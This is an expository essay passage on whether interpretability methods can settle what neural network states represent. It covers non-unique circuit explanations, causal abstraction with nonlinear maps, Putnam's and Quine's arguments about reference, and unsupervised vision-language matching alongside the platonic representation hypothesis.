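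Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm (the "what") and the neurons that carry it out (the "where"). Some researchers start with the where. They look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when they remove the rest, and then assign a logical operation to each of its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

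Other researchers start with an algorithm and search for neurons that match its intermediate steps. They test each match with an interchange intervention. The experimenter records a neuron's activation on one input and inserts it into the network's run on another, then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and checks whether the network's and algorithm's outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network. Both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

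A neuron in a second XOR network shows how two readings can fit the same activations. Its activation is highest when neither input is on, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are. If activations above −0.003 count as "true", the neuron computes "not both inputs are on", but if the cutoff is 0.321, it computes "neither input is on". Either reading can be part of a correct account of XOR, and the circuit containing this neuron has 24 readings in total.

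Disagreement about where a network carries a quantity is often harmless. If two units both carry the pendulum's angle, and either is enough for the prediction, one of them is redundant. Méloux and colleagues count an account that places the angle in one unit as incompatible with an account that places it in the other, because the two describe different causal routes from input to output, but both routes may exist. Disagreement about what a state represents matters more here.

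Even so, the totals overstate how much the readings differ on what the neurons compute. "Not both" and "neither" are both rough descriptions of a neuron that registers how many inputs are on. The search could not return that reading because it allowed only two values per neuron. Some of the 24 readings also differ only in how they treat an impossible case, where both inputs are on and neither is.

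As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were only three neurons wide, and nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model.

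### When the map does the computing

So far, each variable in an algorithm has corresponded to particular neurons, but researchers usually allow a variable to be spread across many neurons and look for it by first rotating the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. They examine what happens if the rotation is replaced with a more general invertible map φ, which recodes a layer's activations h as φ(h). The experimenter replaces part of φ(h) with its value from another input, then uses φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations for the later layers.

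The definition of causal abstraction places no limit on φ. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without such a limit and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that solves the task.

To see why, suppose a version of the camera model only answers whether the weight will be on the left or the right in the next frame. An absurd algorithm for this task counts the dark pixels in the current frame and stores whether the number is odd or even. It then counts again, and gives the right answer if the new count is odd or even as stored, and the wrong answer otherwise. In normal use the two always match, so the algorithm is always right. But if an experimenter replaces a stored "even" with an "odd" from another frame, the answer flips.

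The network presumably contains no such step. But if every frame produces different activations, φ can identify the frame from its activations and write "odd" or "even" into one coordinate. We can also choose φ so that, after a swap, φ⁻¹ returns activations that make the later layers give the opposite answer. The network then passes the test even though φ did the counting.

This construction uses most of the theorem's assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each possible output must be reachable from some activations in every layer. The network also needs enough layers for the algorithm's steps, with a spare neuron in each, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text and digital images. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions on activations and outputs can fail in some networks.

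In practice, flexible maps produced a match even for networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, Pythia language models had to name the recipient in sentences where, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone (the answer is "Juana"). The algorithm stored whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a nonlinear φ, models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. When φ could only be a rotation, the largest model came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

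Restricting φ to linear maps therefore blocks the trivial result, in which researchers can find any variable they like, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do not, so researchers who keep the restriction may miss variables that a network does encode. Even rotations, which are linear, sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also contribute to the result.

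Testing on new cases is another safeguard. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on sentences with names missing from the maps' training data. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a sample or that the learned map would work on other inputs.

The theorem does little to weaken the evidence from the interventions on the Manhattan taxi model, because Beckmann and colleagues computed each intersection's direction by averaging activations, not by searching for whatever change would produce the desired turn.

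### Choosing among the readings that remain

When several readings fit a network, one response is to prefer the simplest. In Othello-GPT, this favours "mine" and "yours", which a linear probe can read, over "black" and "white". But in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, several explanations remained even after selecting for simplicity or sparsity, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than a completely different one.

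Prediction on new inputs is a stronger requirement, but XOR has only four combinations of inputs. Once a reading fits all four, only the effect of noise is left to predict. A language model or a route planner has many more possible inputs on which a false reading could fail.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. This could eliminate circuits that work in isolation but that the complete network does not rely on. They also cite a proposal by Vilas and colleagues, based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience, to check explanations at several levels of description. An explanation of the camera model would then have to fit its individual units, the algorithm they carry out together, and the resulting behaviour.

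One could also accept several readings. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions. For a pendulum, the Lagrangian version uses the angle and its rate of change, and the Hamiltonian version uses the angle and a momentum. If the mass and the length of the rod are fixed, that momentum is the rate of change times a constant. A unit in the network that tracks one therefore tracks the other, and an engineer who wants to make the predicted pendulum swing faster can use either description.

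This is enough for prediction and control, but less satisfactory as an account of what a state is about. If one reading is correct only because it suits the engineer's purpose, the state's content is derived from the engineer. For the state to have original content, something other than that purpose would have to make the reading correct.

### Is there an explanation in the network to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think explanations of a network should aim for more than usefulness. In their view, a network that generalises already contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. This explanation consists of the network's computations over the representations it has learned. A researcher's account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network,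 and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

They support this with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not approximately true. They treat a network that predicts new data well as a theory and infer that its internal states correspond to things in the world. (Even if the states do correspond to things, a match in structure does not settle which things they refer to, because we could permute the things and preserve the structure.) They then apply the same reasoning to the researcher's account of the network. If the account predicts the activations at every layer and the activations pass Harding's tests, they argue, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the account did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

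The XOR networks are a difficult case for uniqueness because thousands of readings succeed equally well, so the success of one is no reason to believe it over the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that the argument depends on novel predictions, which a function with four possible inputs hardly allows. They could add that their standard requires a close match to the activations themselves, not just values on the correct side of a threshold. By that standard, "how many inputs are on" is a better reading than "not both" or "neither".

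The account that best matches a network's activations is a complete record of its arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that every network has such an account but reject it as too long to be illuminating. Any shorter account is less accurate, and they concede that the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on what the interpreter wants to do. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that a network can be interpreted only "at a given scale of precision", and add that the interpreter must also choose how to measure precision.

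They could still say that there is one ur-explanation, which researchers describe in more or less detail. But they define it as an idealised explanation, and different idealisations leave out different things. Their argument gives good reason to think that some accounts of a network are closer to the truth than others, but it doesn't show that one account is closest for every purpose.

This more modest realism lets us reject the odd-or-even reading of the camera model, because φ performs the step that the reading attributes to the network. But it gives us no way to choose between the pendulum's angle and its sideways displacement.

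## Why matching structure does not by itself fix reference

Suppose researchers settled on one reading of the camera model, and on that reading its internal states stood in exactly the same relations to one another as the things in the laboratory do. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. The match does not by itself show that each state refers to the thing it matches, because the same structure matches many other things equally well unless something restricts which things and relations count.

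### Three objects and a permutation

Suppose a language has three names, "Pendulum", "Camera" and "Lamp", and three predicates, "swings", "faces" and "lights". The pendulum swings, the camera faces it and the lamp lights it. A permutation π of the three objects sends the pendulum to the camera, the camera to the lamp, and the lamp to the pendulum. Applying π to everything in the ordinary reading gives a second reading.

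| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Pendulum" | the pendulum | the camera |
| "Camera" | the camera | the lamp |
| "Lamp" | the lamp | the pendulum |
| "swings" | true of the pendulum | true of the camera |
| "faces" | true of the camera and the pendulum, in that order | true of the lamp and the camera, in that order |
| "lights" | true of the lamp and the pendulum, in that order | true of the pendulum and the camera, in that order |

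"Camera faces Pendulum" is true on the ordinary reading. It is also true on the permuted reading, where the two names refer to the lamp and the camera, and "faces" is true of that pair. "Lamp swings" is false on both readings, since on the permuted one "Lamp" refers to the pendulum and "swings" is true only of the camera. In general, a predicate is true of an object on the ordinary reading exactly when it is true of that object's image under π on the permuted reading. Words such as "not", "and", "some" and "every" depend only on which objects the predicates are true of. Every sentence in the language therefore keeps its truth value, although all six expressions have changed their reference.

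In *Structure and Categoricity*, Button and Walsh (2016) call this recipe the Push-Through Construction. It works for any one-to-one mapping, including one onto entirely different objects. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used it to ask what, if anything, fixes reference. In one of his examples, there are exactly as many cats as cherries, and a permutation that sends every cat to a cherry makes "cat" apply to cherries.

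Observation does not obviously fix reference either. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues that many interpretations agree with everything anyone will ever measure. His proof uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a substantial result in logic. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument hardly needs the theorem, since any consistent theory is true on some interpretation if the world has enough things in it.

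Putnam also applies the problem to the brain, which cognitive psychologists of the time often compared to a computer that calculates in an inner language, "mentalese". He asks how this language could describe anything outside the computer if understanding it consists only of having a program for using it, and the program deals only with what is inside the computer. The same question arises for the activations of a neural network.

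### Rabbits, proxies and Newman's objection

W. V. Quine had already reached a similar conclusion from the problem of translation. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". A visiting linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief temporal stage of one, so pointing cannot show which of these the word refers to. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but interpreting the answer requires translating the word for "same", and more than one translation of that word can fit the speaker's answers.

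Quine later used proxy functions, which replace each object in a theory with another, one for one. In one example, he replaces the cat Tabitha with the universe minus Tabitha. If we also reinterpret "is asleep" to mean "is the universe minus something asleep", then "Tabitha is asleep" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and people will agree to it when they see the same things. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference.

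The mathematician Max Newman had found the central difficulty decades earlier. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, responded to Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the external world. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always go with related members of the other. For example, four people might form a ring in which each knows two of the others.

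We can also make a ring out of a spoon, a lighthouse, a sparrow and the number nine by defining a relation that holds between the spoon and the lighthouse, the lighthouse and the sparrow, the sparrow and the number nine, and the number nine and the spoon. Any four things form a ring under some relation, so we learn almost nothing from being told that such a relation exists, except that there are four things. The claim that four people form a ring under acquaintance is informative because we specified the relation in advance and the claim could be false. Newman concluded that if we knew only the structure of the world, we would know little more than how many things it contains.

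Sutter and colleagues proved a related theorem about causal abstraction. If researchers may choose any map between a network and an algorithm, finding a match shows very little.

### Causes, and "just more theory"

The obvious reply to the permutation argument is that the permuted reading leaves out what causes people to use their words. The pendulum, not the camera, causes the observer to write "pendulum", just as cats, not cherries, cause us to say "cat".

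Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", which we can reinterpret like any other. Suppose we add "Pendulum causes uses of the word 'Pendulum'" to the small language, and the permutation maps each word to itself. On the permuted reading, "Pendulum" refers to the camera and "causes" is true of the camera and those uses, so the new sentence remains true and does not exclude that reading. Putnam argues that the causal theory cannot attach other words to their referents unless some "metaphysical glue" already attaches "causes" to one relation.

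Lewis replies that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The constraint requires an interpretation to assign words to things that actually cause their use, not to make our statement about causes true. The permuted reading makes the statement true by changing what "causes" means, but it still assigns "Pendulum" to an object that doesn't cause people to use the word.

Lewis also explains why Putnam's move is hard to beat in argument. Whatever constraint a defender proposes, a challenger can ask how the words of the proposal got their reference. Lewis holds that the defender can never win this exchange, but that the proposal may still be correct.

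Lewis's reply seems right, and the camera model helps show why. The model contains no theory of reference for anyone to reinterpret, and light from the weight reaches the sensor regardless of how we use the word "causes". But the reply shows only that a causal constraint could fix reference, not that causes alone are enough. A rabbit and its undetached parts both help to cause an utterance of "gavagai". Putnam remarks that textbooks may well be the dominant cause of our beliefs about electrons. Button and Walsh note that causation is little help with mathematics, where it is unclear what makes "27" refer to 27 and not to some other abstract object.

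More developed causal views explain a word's reference by its history in a community. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), use this idea to argue that a language model's words can refer even if the model has no access to that history.

### Natural properties as better referents

Lewis looks for the missing constraint in the referents. Most classes of things are jumbles with nothing in common, but a few, such as the things with a given electric charge, reflect real similarities in nature. Lewis proposes that these few are more eligible as referents, and that the correct interpretation best balances making our theory true with assigning eligible referents to its words.

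Lewis holds that the fundamental properties of physics are the most eligible referents, and that other properties are less eligible the longer their definitions in terms of physics. Cats and puddles require long definitions, but an arbitrary class would require a far longer one. A term can still refer to something strange if there is good reason for it. For example, Lewis refers to an object made up of some coffee, the ink in a sentence, a sparrow and his left shoe, and he succeeds because he has described it.

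This works well against permutations of the whole world. The things that swing share much of their physics, while a random permutation would map them to unrelated objects. Putnam called talk of such privileged classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answers that physicists already claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that anyone who takes physics at face value should accept the distinction between privileged classes and the rest.

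Eligibility is less useful when the alternatives are about equally eligible. Lewis concedes in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts seem at most a little less eligible than rabbits. The angle of a pendulum and its sideways displacement are both ordinary physical quantities. So are the rotated latents u and v in the world of two pendulums, since for small swings of identical pendulums u is proportional to the displacement of their shared centre of mass. Eligibility therefore gives at best a weak reason to prefer either the left pendulum's angle or u over the other.

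One could instead accept that structure does not fix reference but deny that meaning requires reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a version of this view from Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Few people have perceived a quark or a prime number, yet the words are meaningful. A permutation preserves all the relations between concepts, so it does not undermine meaning in this sense. But the view does not answer the question about reference.

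### What the encoder adds

An identifiability theorem is more than a purely structural claim. Klindt and colleagues' theorem about LeJEPA concerns the particular latents that produced the images, and the path from those latents through the camera and the encoder to the codes is a relation specified in advance, as Newman required. His objection would apply to a purely structural version of the theorem, which would claim only that some quantities somewhere have the same structure as the codes.

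The two damped pendulums are identical and move independently, so exchanging them would leave all the statistics of their motion unchanged. Suppose one unit tracks each pendulum, and an engineer has a long record of both units' activations but has lost the camera and the images. The engineer cannot tell from the record which unit tracks the left pendulum. If the camera were still connected, the engineer could push the left pendulum and see which unit responds. The same test rules out more distant candidates, such as two buoys in a harbour that happen to bob with exactly the same statistics, because pushing a buoy affects neither unit.

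The camera connection therefore anchors the units to the pendulums only in the sense that the units track them. The front half of the weight moves with the rest of it, so a unit that tracks the weight also tracks its front half, much as speakers say "gavagai" when both rabbits and rabbit parts are present. The unit also tracks the image on the sensor.

Roeder and colleagues' theorem about language models provides a different anchor, which connects the embeddings to texts but not to anything the texts describe.

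A similarity structure alone has neither kind of anchor. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a study by Abdou and colleagues of models trained on text. The similarities between the models' activations for colour words modestly but significantly matched the similarities between the colours. Suppose we delete the words and keep only the table of similarities between the activations. If colours formed a perfectly regular circle, we could rotate it by a third of a turn, moving red to green and green to blue, and the table would fit the colours exactly as well as before.

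Real colours are less regular, so one matching might fit better than all the others, and researchers have tested how often the best match is correct. But to look for the best match, someone must first decide that the candidates are colours and that the relation to preserve is how similar they look to people, and neither decision is in the table.

### Correspondences that a model exploits

Williams asks what would turn a correspondence into a representation. The standard example is a rat's place cells, brain cells that are each most active in one location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of how rats plan, the brain uses these connections to find a short route to a goal, and the better the connections match the layout, the better the route. Williams calls a correspondence used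 in this way "exploited" and gives two requirements for exploitation.

First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. The slightly different shades of neurons might happen to mirror something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to the shades. For language models, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, some of its layers in effect added a vector that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added the same vector while the model processed other countries, and it often moved the output towards "Beijing" for China or "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The vector had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that some models use certain relations between vectors, but Williams stresses that each proposed correspondence needs its own evidence.

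The system's success must also depend on how well its internal relations match the external ones. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids, but the asteroids do not help explain how the frog catches flies. This requirement also answers the permutation argument. We could map countries and capitals onto asteroids and define a relation among the asteroids with the same structure as "capital of". But moving Poland's capital could change how accurate the system's answers about Poland are, while rearranging the asteroids would not.

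The models Williams considers receive text, produce text and learn almost entirely from text, so their tasks seem to concern only text. A model's internal states might match the structure of colours only because they match how people use colour words, which has a similar structure to the colours. In that case, the patterns of word use would explain the model's success.

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital. If its task is to predict what people will write, it has succeeded. Williams proposes that the task depends on which outcomes shaped the model's behaviour in training. Next-word prediction rewards probable continuations, true or false. Training on human judgements can reward an answer for being accurate or helpful, so Williams argues that models trained this way can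 acquire tasks that involve getting facts right. (The judges can only reward what they believe is accurate, though. If they had missed the news about Kraków, they would reward "Warsaw" too.)

Even a model that only predicts text might exploit a correspondence with the world. To continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and then predict a plausible mistake. Or it could rely on which country and city names occur together. Williams suggests an intervention to distinguish these two cases. Facts and word patterns sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". In such cases, researchers could shift the model's internal geometry towards the true capitals or towards the patterns in text. If the first change improves performance more, the model exploits the correspondence with the world. For a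 pure text predictor, performance means how well it predicts text, including people's common mistakes.

Chen and colleagues ran roughly half of this experiment. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models. Moving a city's activations away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, although both models had learned only to predict text, and did not test whether the activations correspond to word patterns instead. The experiment therefore shows that the models use information aligned with geography, but not whether that information is about places or about how people write about them.

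### Unknown facts and missing facts

A question is underdetermined if it has an answer that the data do not establish, and indeterminate if it has no answer at all. A log of angles and times leaves the length of a pendulum's rod underdetermined, but the rod has a length that someone could measure with a tape measure. Quine held that reference is indeterminate, because rival translations can fit everything a speaker does or could do, and he thought there was nothing further for a translation to be right about. Anyone who accepts a causal constraint or Lewis's eligibility rejects that last claim, since on those views there can be a fact about what "gavagai" refers to that the linguist does not discover by questioning speakers.

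Putnam did not accept radical indeterminacy either. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that he used it to argue against metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, could be false. He proposed explaining our understanding of a language by our ability to verify its sentences.

Both kinds of problem can affect a trained network. Suppose we train one copy of the log model on the observer's log and another on a statistically identical log generated by a computer program. If reference depends on causal history, the first model's states may refer to a pendulum, and the second's cannot refer to it in the same way. Someone with only the two models and their logs could not tell which model was which, but the difference would be real, and visiting the laboratory might reveal it.

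Whether the camera model's unit refers to the weight or to its front half is a different question. Even with a complete record of the network's parameters, its training and the path of the light, an engineer would have no obvious place to look for a further fact if causes, eligibility and the model's task favoured neither candidate. Lewis accepts moderate indeterminacy of this kind, in which the rival referents have much in common. He cites the word "mass" in Newton's physics, which fits two quantities that physicists learned to distinguish only after relativity. A unit whose reference was indeterminate between the weight and its front half would still not refer to the lamp.

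## Whether words can be matched to things from patterns of similarity alone

In ordinary text, "cat" appears in much the same contexts as "dog" and in very different ones from "airplane". Photographs of cats also look more like photographs of dogs than photographs of airplanes. If enough of the similarities between words match those between pictures, someone with a language model and a vision model might be able to work out which word goes with which pictures without any labelled pairs. The permutation argument does not rule this out, because we choose similarity in advance as the relation to preserve, and a wrong pairing can fail to preserve it.

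### Four words and four piles of photographs

Suppose a language model supplies the similarities between the words "cat", "dog", "ship" and "airplane", and a vision model supplies the similarities between four unlabelled piles of photographs. There are 24 ways to match the words to the piles. To score a matching, we take each of the six pairs of words, square the difference between their text similarity and the image similarity of their piles, and add up the squares. The table shows this calculation for the correct matching and for a reversed one, in which "cat" goes with the airplanes, "dog" with the ships, "ship" with the dogs and "airplane" with the cats.

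| Words | Text | Images, correct pairing | Images, reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ship, airplane | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| dog, ship | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| cat, ship | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| dog, airplane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| cat, airplane | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum of squared differences | | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The correct pairing has the lowest sum of all 24, so we could find it without labels. The pairing with the next lowest sum, 0.06, differs only in swapping the cats and the dogs.

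With different numbers, ships could be as similar to airplanes as cats are to dogs (0.8), and cats as similar to ships as dogs are to airplanes (0.1), in both text and images. The correct pairing and the reversed one would then both have a sum of zero, although the reversed one gets every word wrong. No amount of computing could tell which pairing is correct, because the similarities are the only evidence and they fit both perfectly.

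The pendulum has a symmetry of this kind. If it swings equally far to both sides, exchanging left and right preserves every similarity between its positions. An engineer matching the log model's states to the camera model's could therefore pair "eleven degrees left" with frames that show the weight eleven degrees to the right. This matching would fit as well as the correct one, unless something else in the log or the room broke the symmetry.

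### Why more concepts help

Testing this on real data goes back to *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019). Roads and Love wanted to know whether children could in principle learn the names of objects without anyone pointing at the objects and naming them. They took similarities between words from a very large text corpus, and similarities between objects from records of which objects appear together in about nine million photographs. For a given pairing of words with pictured objects, they then computed how well the two sets of similarities agreed.

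More accurate pairings generally had better agreement, and the relationship was stronger with more concepts. The rank correlation between a pairing's accuracy and its agreement was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. We should expect this, because 10 concepts have 45 similarities between them and 300 have 44,850, and a wrong pairing has to match nearly all of them by luck to agree well. Two concepts have only one similarity, which stays the same when we exchange them.

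Roads and Love also found "misleading mappings", wrong pairings with higher agreement than the correct one. Mistakes within a category were the easiest to miss. Exchanging two birds, two fruits or two musical instruments lowered the agreement by 0.16% on average, while exchanging items from different categories, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31%. Adding a third set of similarities, from audio clips, made the correct pairing stand out more, especially when there were few concepts.

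These results show that the similarities contain information about the correct pairing, but not that anyone could use it to find that pairing. Roads and Love already knew the correct pairing and sampled pairings at each level of accuracy. Most of their image data consisted of labels that people or software had attached to the photographs, so the "visual" similarities came from lists of named objects. When they repeated the analysis with a network that had learned from pixels alone, the correct pairing still did relatively well.

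The method is presented as an answer to Quine's "gavagai" problem. It may help a learner decide whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or grass, but not whether it refers to rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

### Searching for the best pairing

Ten words and ten piles of photographs have about 3.6 million possible pairings, and a hundred of each have more than 10¹⁵⁷. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, carried out the search. Let Xᵢⱼ be the distance between image classes i and j, and let Yₖₗ be the distance between words k and l. They look for the pairing π, which assigns word π(i) to class i, that minimises

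Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))².

This is a quadratic assignment problem. Each term depends on two assignments, so we can't choose the best word for the cats without also deciding about the dogs. No efficient method is known for solving such problems in general, and standard solvers often returned pairings that looked good but were mostly wrong. Schnaus and colleagues therefore built a solver, which found provably optimal pairings for up to 40 classes in their comparison.

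One study tested 32 vision models and 27 language models. It represented each image class by the average embedding of its photographs, and each word by its average embedding over several prompts containing it. Ten classes were few enough to check every possible way of pairing words with classes. Most combinations of models did better than the 10% expected by chance, and the best vision model, DINOv2, got all ten classes right on one dataset, CINIC-10. DINOv2 learns from images without labels, so this success doesn't depend on its having been told the categories.

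Other combinations did badly. On CIFAR-10, which has the same ten categories, the best pairing between one language model and the vision model CLIP was only about 20% correct, even though CLIP was trained on captioned images. The solver had found the pairing with the lowest distortion, so the errors came from the similarities rather than the search.

Accuracy also fell as the number of classes rose towards 100. To find larger sets that could be matched accurately, Schnaus and colleagues selected the subsets of classes whose vision and language distances agreed best. Matching was then accurate for many subsets of fewer than 40 classes. But this selection uses the true pairing, because it compares the distance between two image classes with the distance between their correct names. The experiment therefore shows that well-matched sets of classes exist, without showing that someone could find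 them without labels.

They also built an image classifier without labelled images. An algorithm sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters, and the solver matched the clusters to the ten class names. The best of the six combinations of models classified 51.1% of the photographs correctly and the worst 26.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the researchers had supplied the right ten names, and choosing them from an English dictionary would be much harder.

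One of their supporting experiments gives little evidence about what the models had learned. They started with the correct pairing of images and captions, shuffled a growing share of the pairs, and found that the agreement fell steadily. An appendix reports the same steady fall for vision networks with random weights, and even for raw pixel values, although the agreement was lower throughout. Photographs of related things often have similar colours, as when many animals appear against green landscapes, and an untrained network roughly preserves the distances between its inputs. The shuffling test can therefore detect structure that was already in the photographs. Finding the correct pairing from scratch is a much harder test, so the appendix does not undermine the matching results.

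### From classes to single images

Matching averages of many photographs is easier than matching one photograph to one caption. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task, matching single images to captions, using separate collections in which no caption described any of the images. Their method groups each collection into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities. It then alternates between pairing images with captions under the current rotation of the image space and using those pairs to compute a better rotation.

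To test the result, they measured what share of captions ranked ahead of the true one for each new image. The average was 15%, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. The method usually found the right kind of scene but missed the details. On the CIFAR-10 task, with one of the model pairs from the 2025 study, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 69.1%. The method also worked when the images and captions came from different datasets, though somewhat less well.

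The method's success depended heavily on how similar the two models' geometries were. The standard ways to measure that similarity require matched pairs, so someone with only unpaired data cannot yet reliably tell whether the method will work.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, made the search more dependable by combining models. Several vision models can process the same photographs, so we know which of their vectors belong together, and the same is true of language models and captions. They pooled seven vision encoders into one space and three text encoders into another, then searched for a single match between the two. They counted an alignment as a failure if more than 5% of captions ranked ahead of the true one. When they matched each vision encoder to each text encoder separately, 68 of 105 attempts failed, but with pooling none did. The pooled spaces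 were more similar in geometry than any single pair of encoders, which fits Roads and Love's earlier finding that an additional source of similarities helps.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Blind matching can only work if vision and language models organise the world in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, text and images are like different shadows of the same world.

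Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model. They then counted how many of the ten images had their captions in the second list. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more items to choose from. With 1,024 items, the two lists shared 13.5% of their members. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%, which is still far above chance, but most pairs of lists had nothing in common. Under the same conditions, lists from two vision models or two language models still overlapped by at least 35%.

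For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in a small collection may be the only other car, so both models choose it. In a large collection, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both choices are reasonable. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so details missing from short captions don't fully explain the difference.

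The tendency of more capable language models to align better with vision also looks weaker than it did in 2024. When Koepke and colleagues tested newer language models on the original 1,024 items, those with higher scores on reasoning benchmarks were no longer better aligned. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by how well they predicted text.

Another problem is that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). With only about a thousand items and thousands of dimensions, two unrelated sets of vectors will appear somewhat similar. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so networks with more layers get more chances at a high score.

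Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times, repeat the whole calculation each time, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled pairings exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4, for example, becomes 0.17. For a common measure that compares all the similarities at once, linear CKA, calibration cut the correlation between alignment and a language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For overlap between lists of ten neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on the overall geometry, and offer this as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis.

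This is compatible with the finding that only coarse structure is shared, because the two studies use different scales. Gröger and colleagues used the original 1,024 items, where ten neighbours are about 1% of the collection. They call structure at that scale local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues pointed out that the local and global measures being compared also differed in whether they used the sizes of the similarities. The local measure used only which items were neighbours, while the global ones also depended on those sizes. They therefore introduced a global measure that ignores sizes. For each model, it connects all the items in the shortest possible network without loops, then counts the links that the two models' networks share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of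 vision and language models shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally grew with the models' capability.

The alignment weakened at both scales when the lengths of the shared links also had to agree. At one strict setting, a link whose length differed by 1% between the models counted as about 37% of a full match, and the average score fell to less than 6% of its original value. The advantage of more capable models also shrank, which is more informative than the lower score because any stricter test will lower the score.

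The new measure may be less global than it sounds, because the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. This may partly explain why the measure's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local measure. You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 items, so their result doesn't show agreement at the fine scale where Koepke and colleagues found little. Their result still suggests that a blind matching method should rely more on the order of similarities than on their exact sizes. *RankAlign* (2026) describes such a method, which converts the similarities to ranks before searching for a pairing.

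### What a successful match would show

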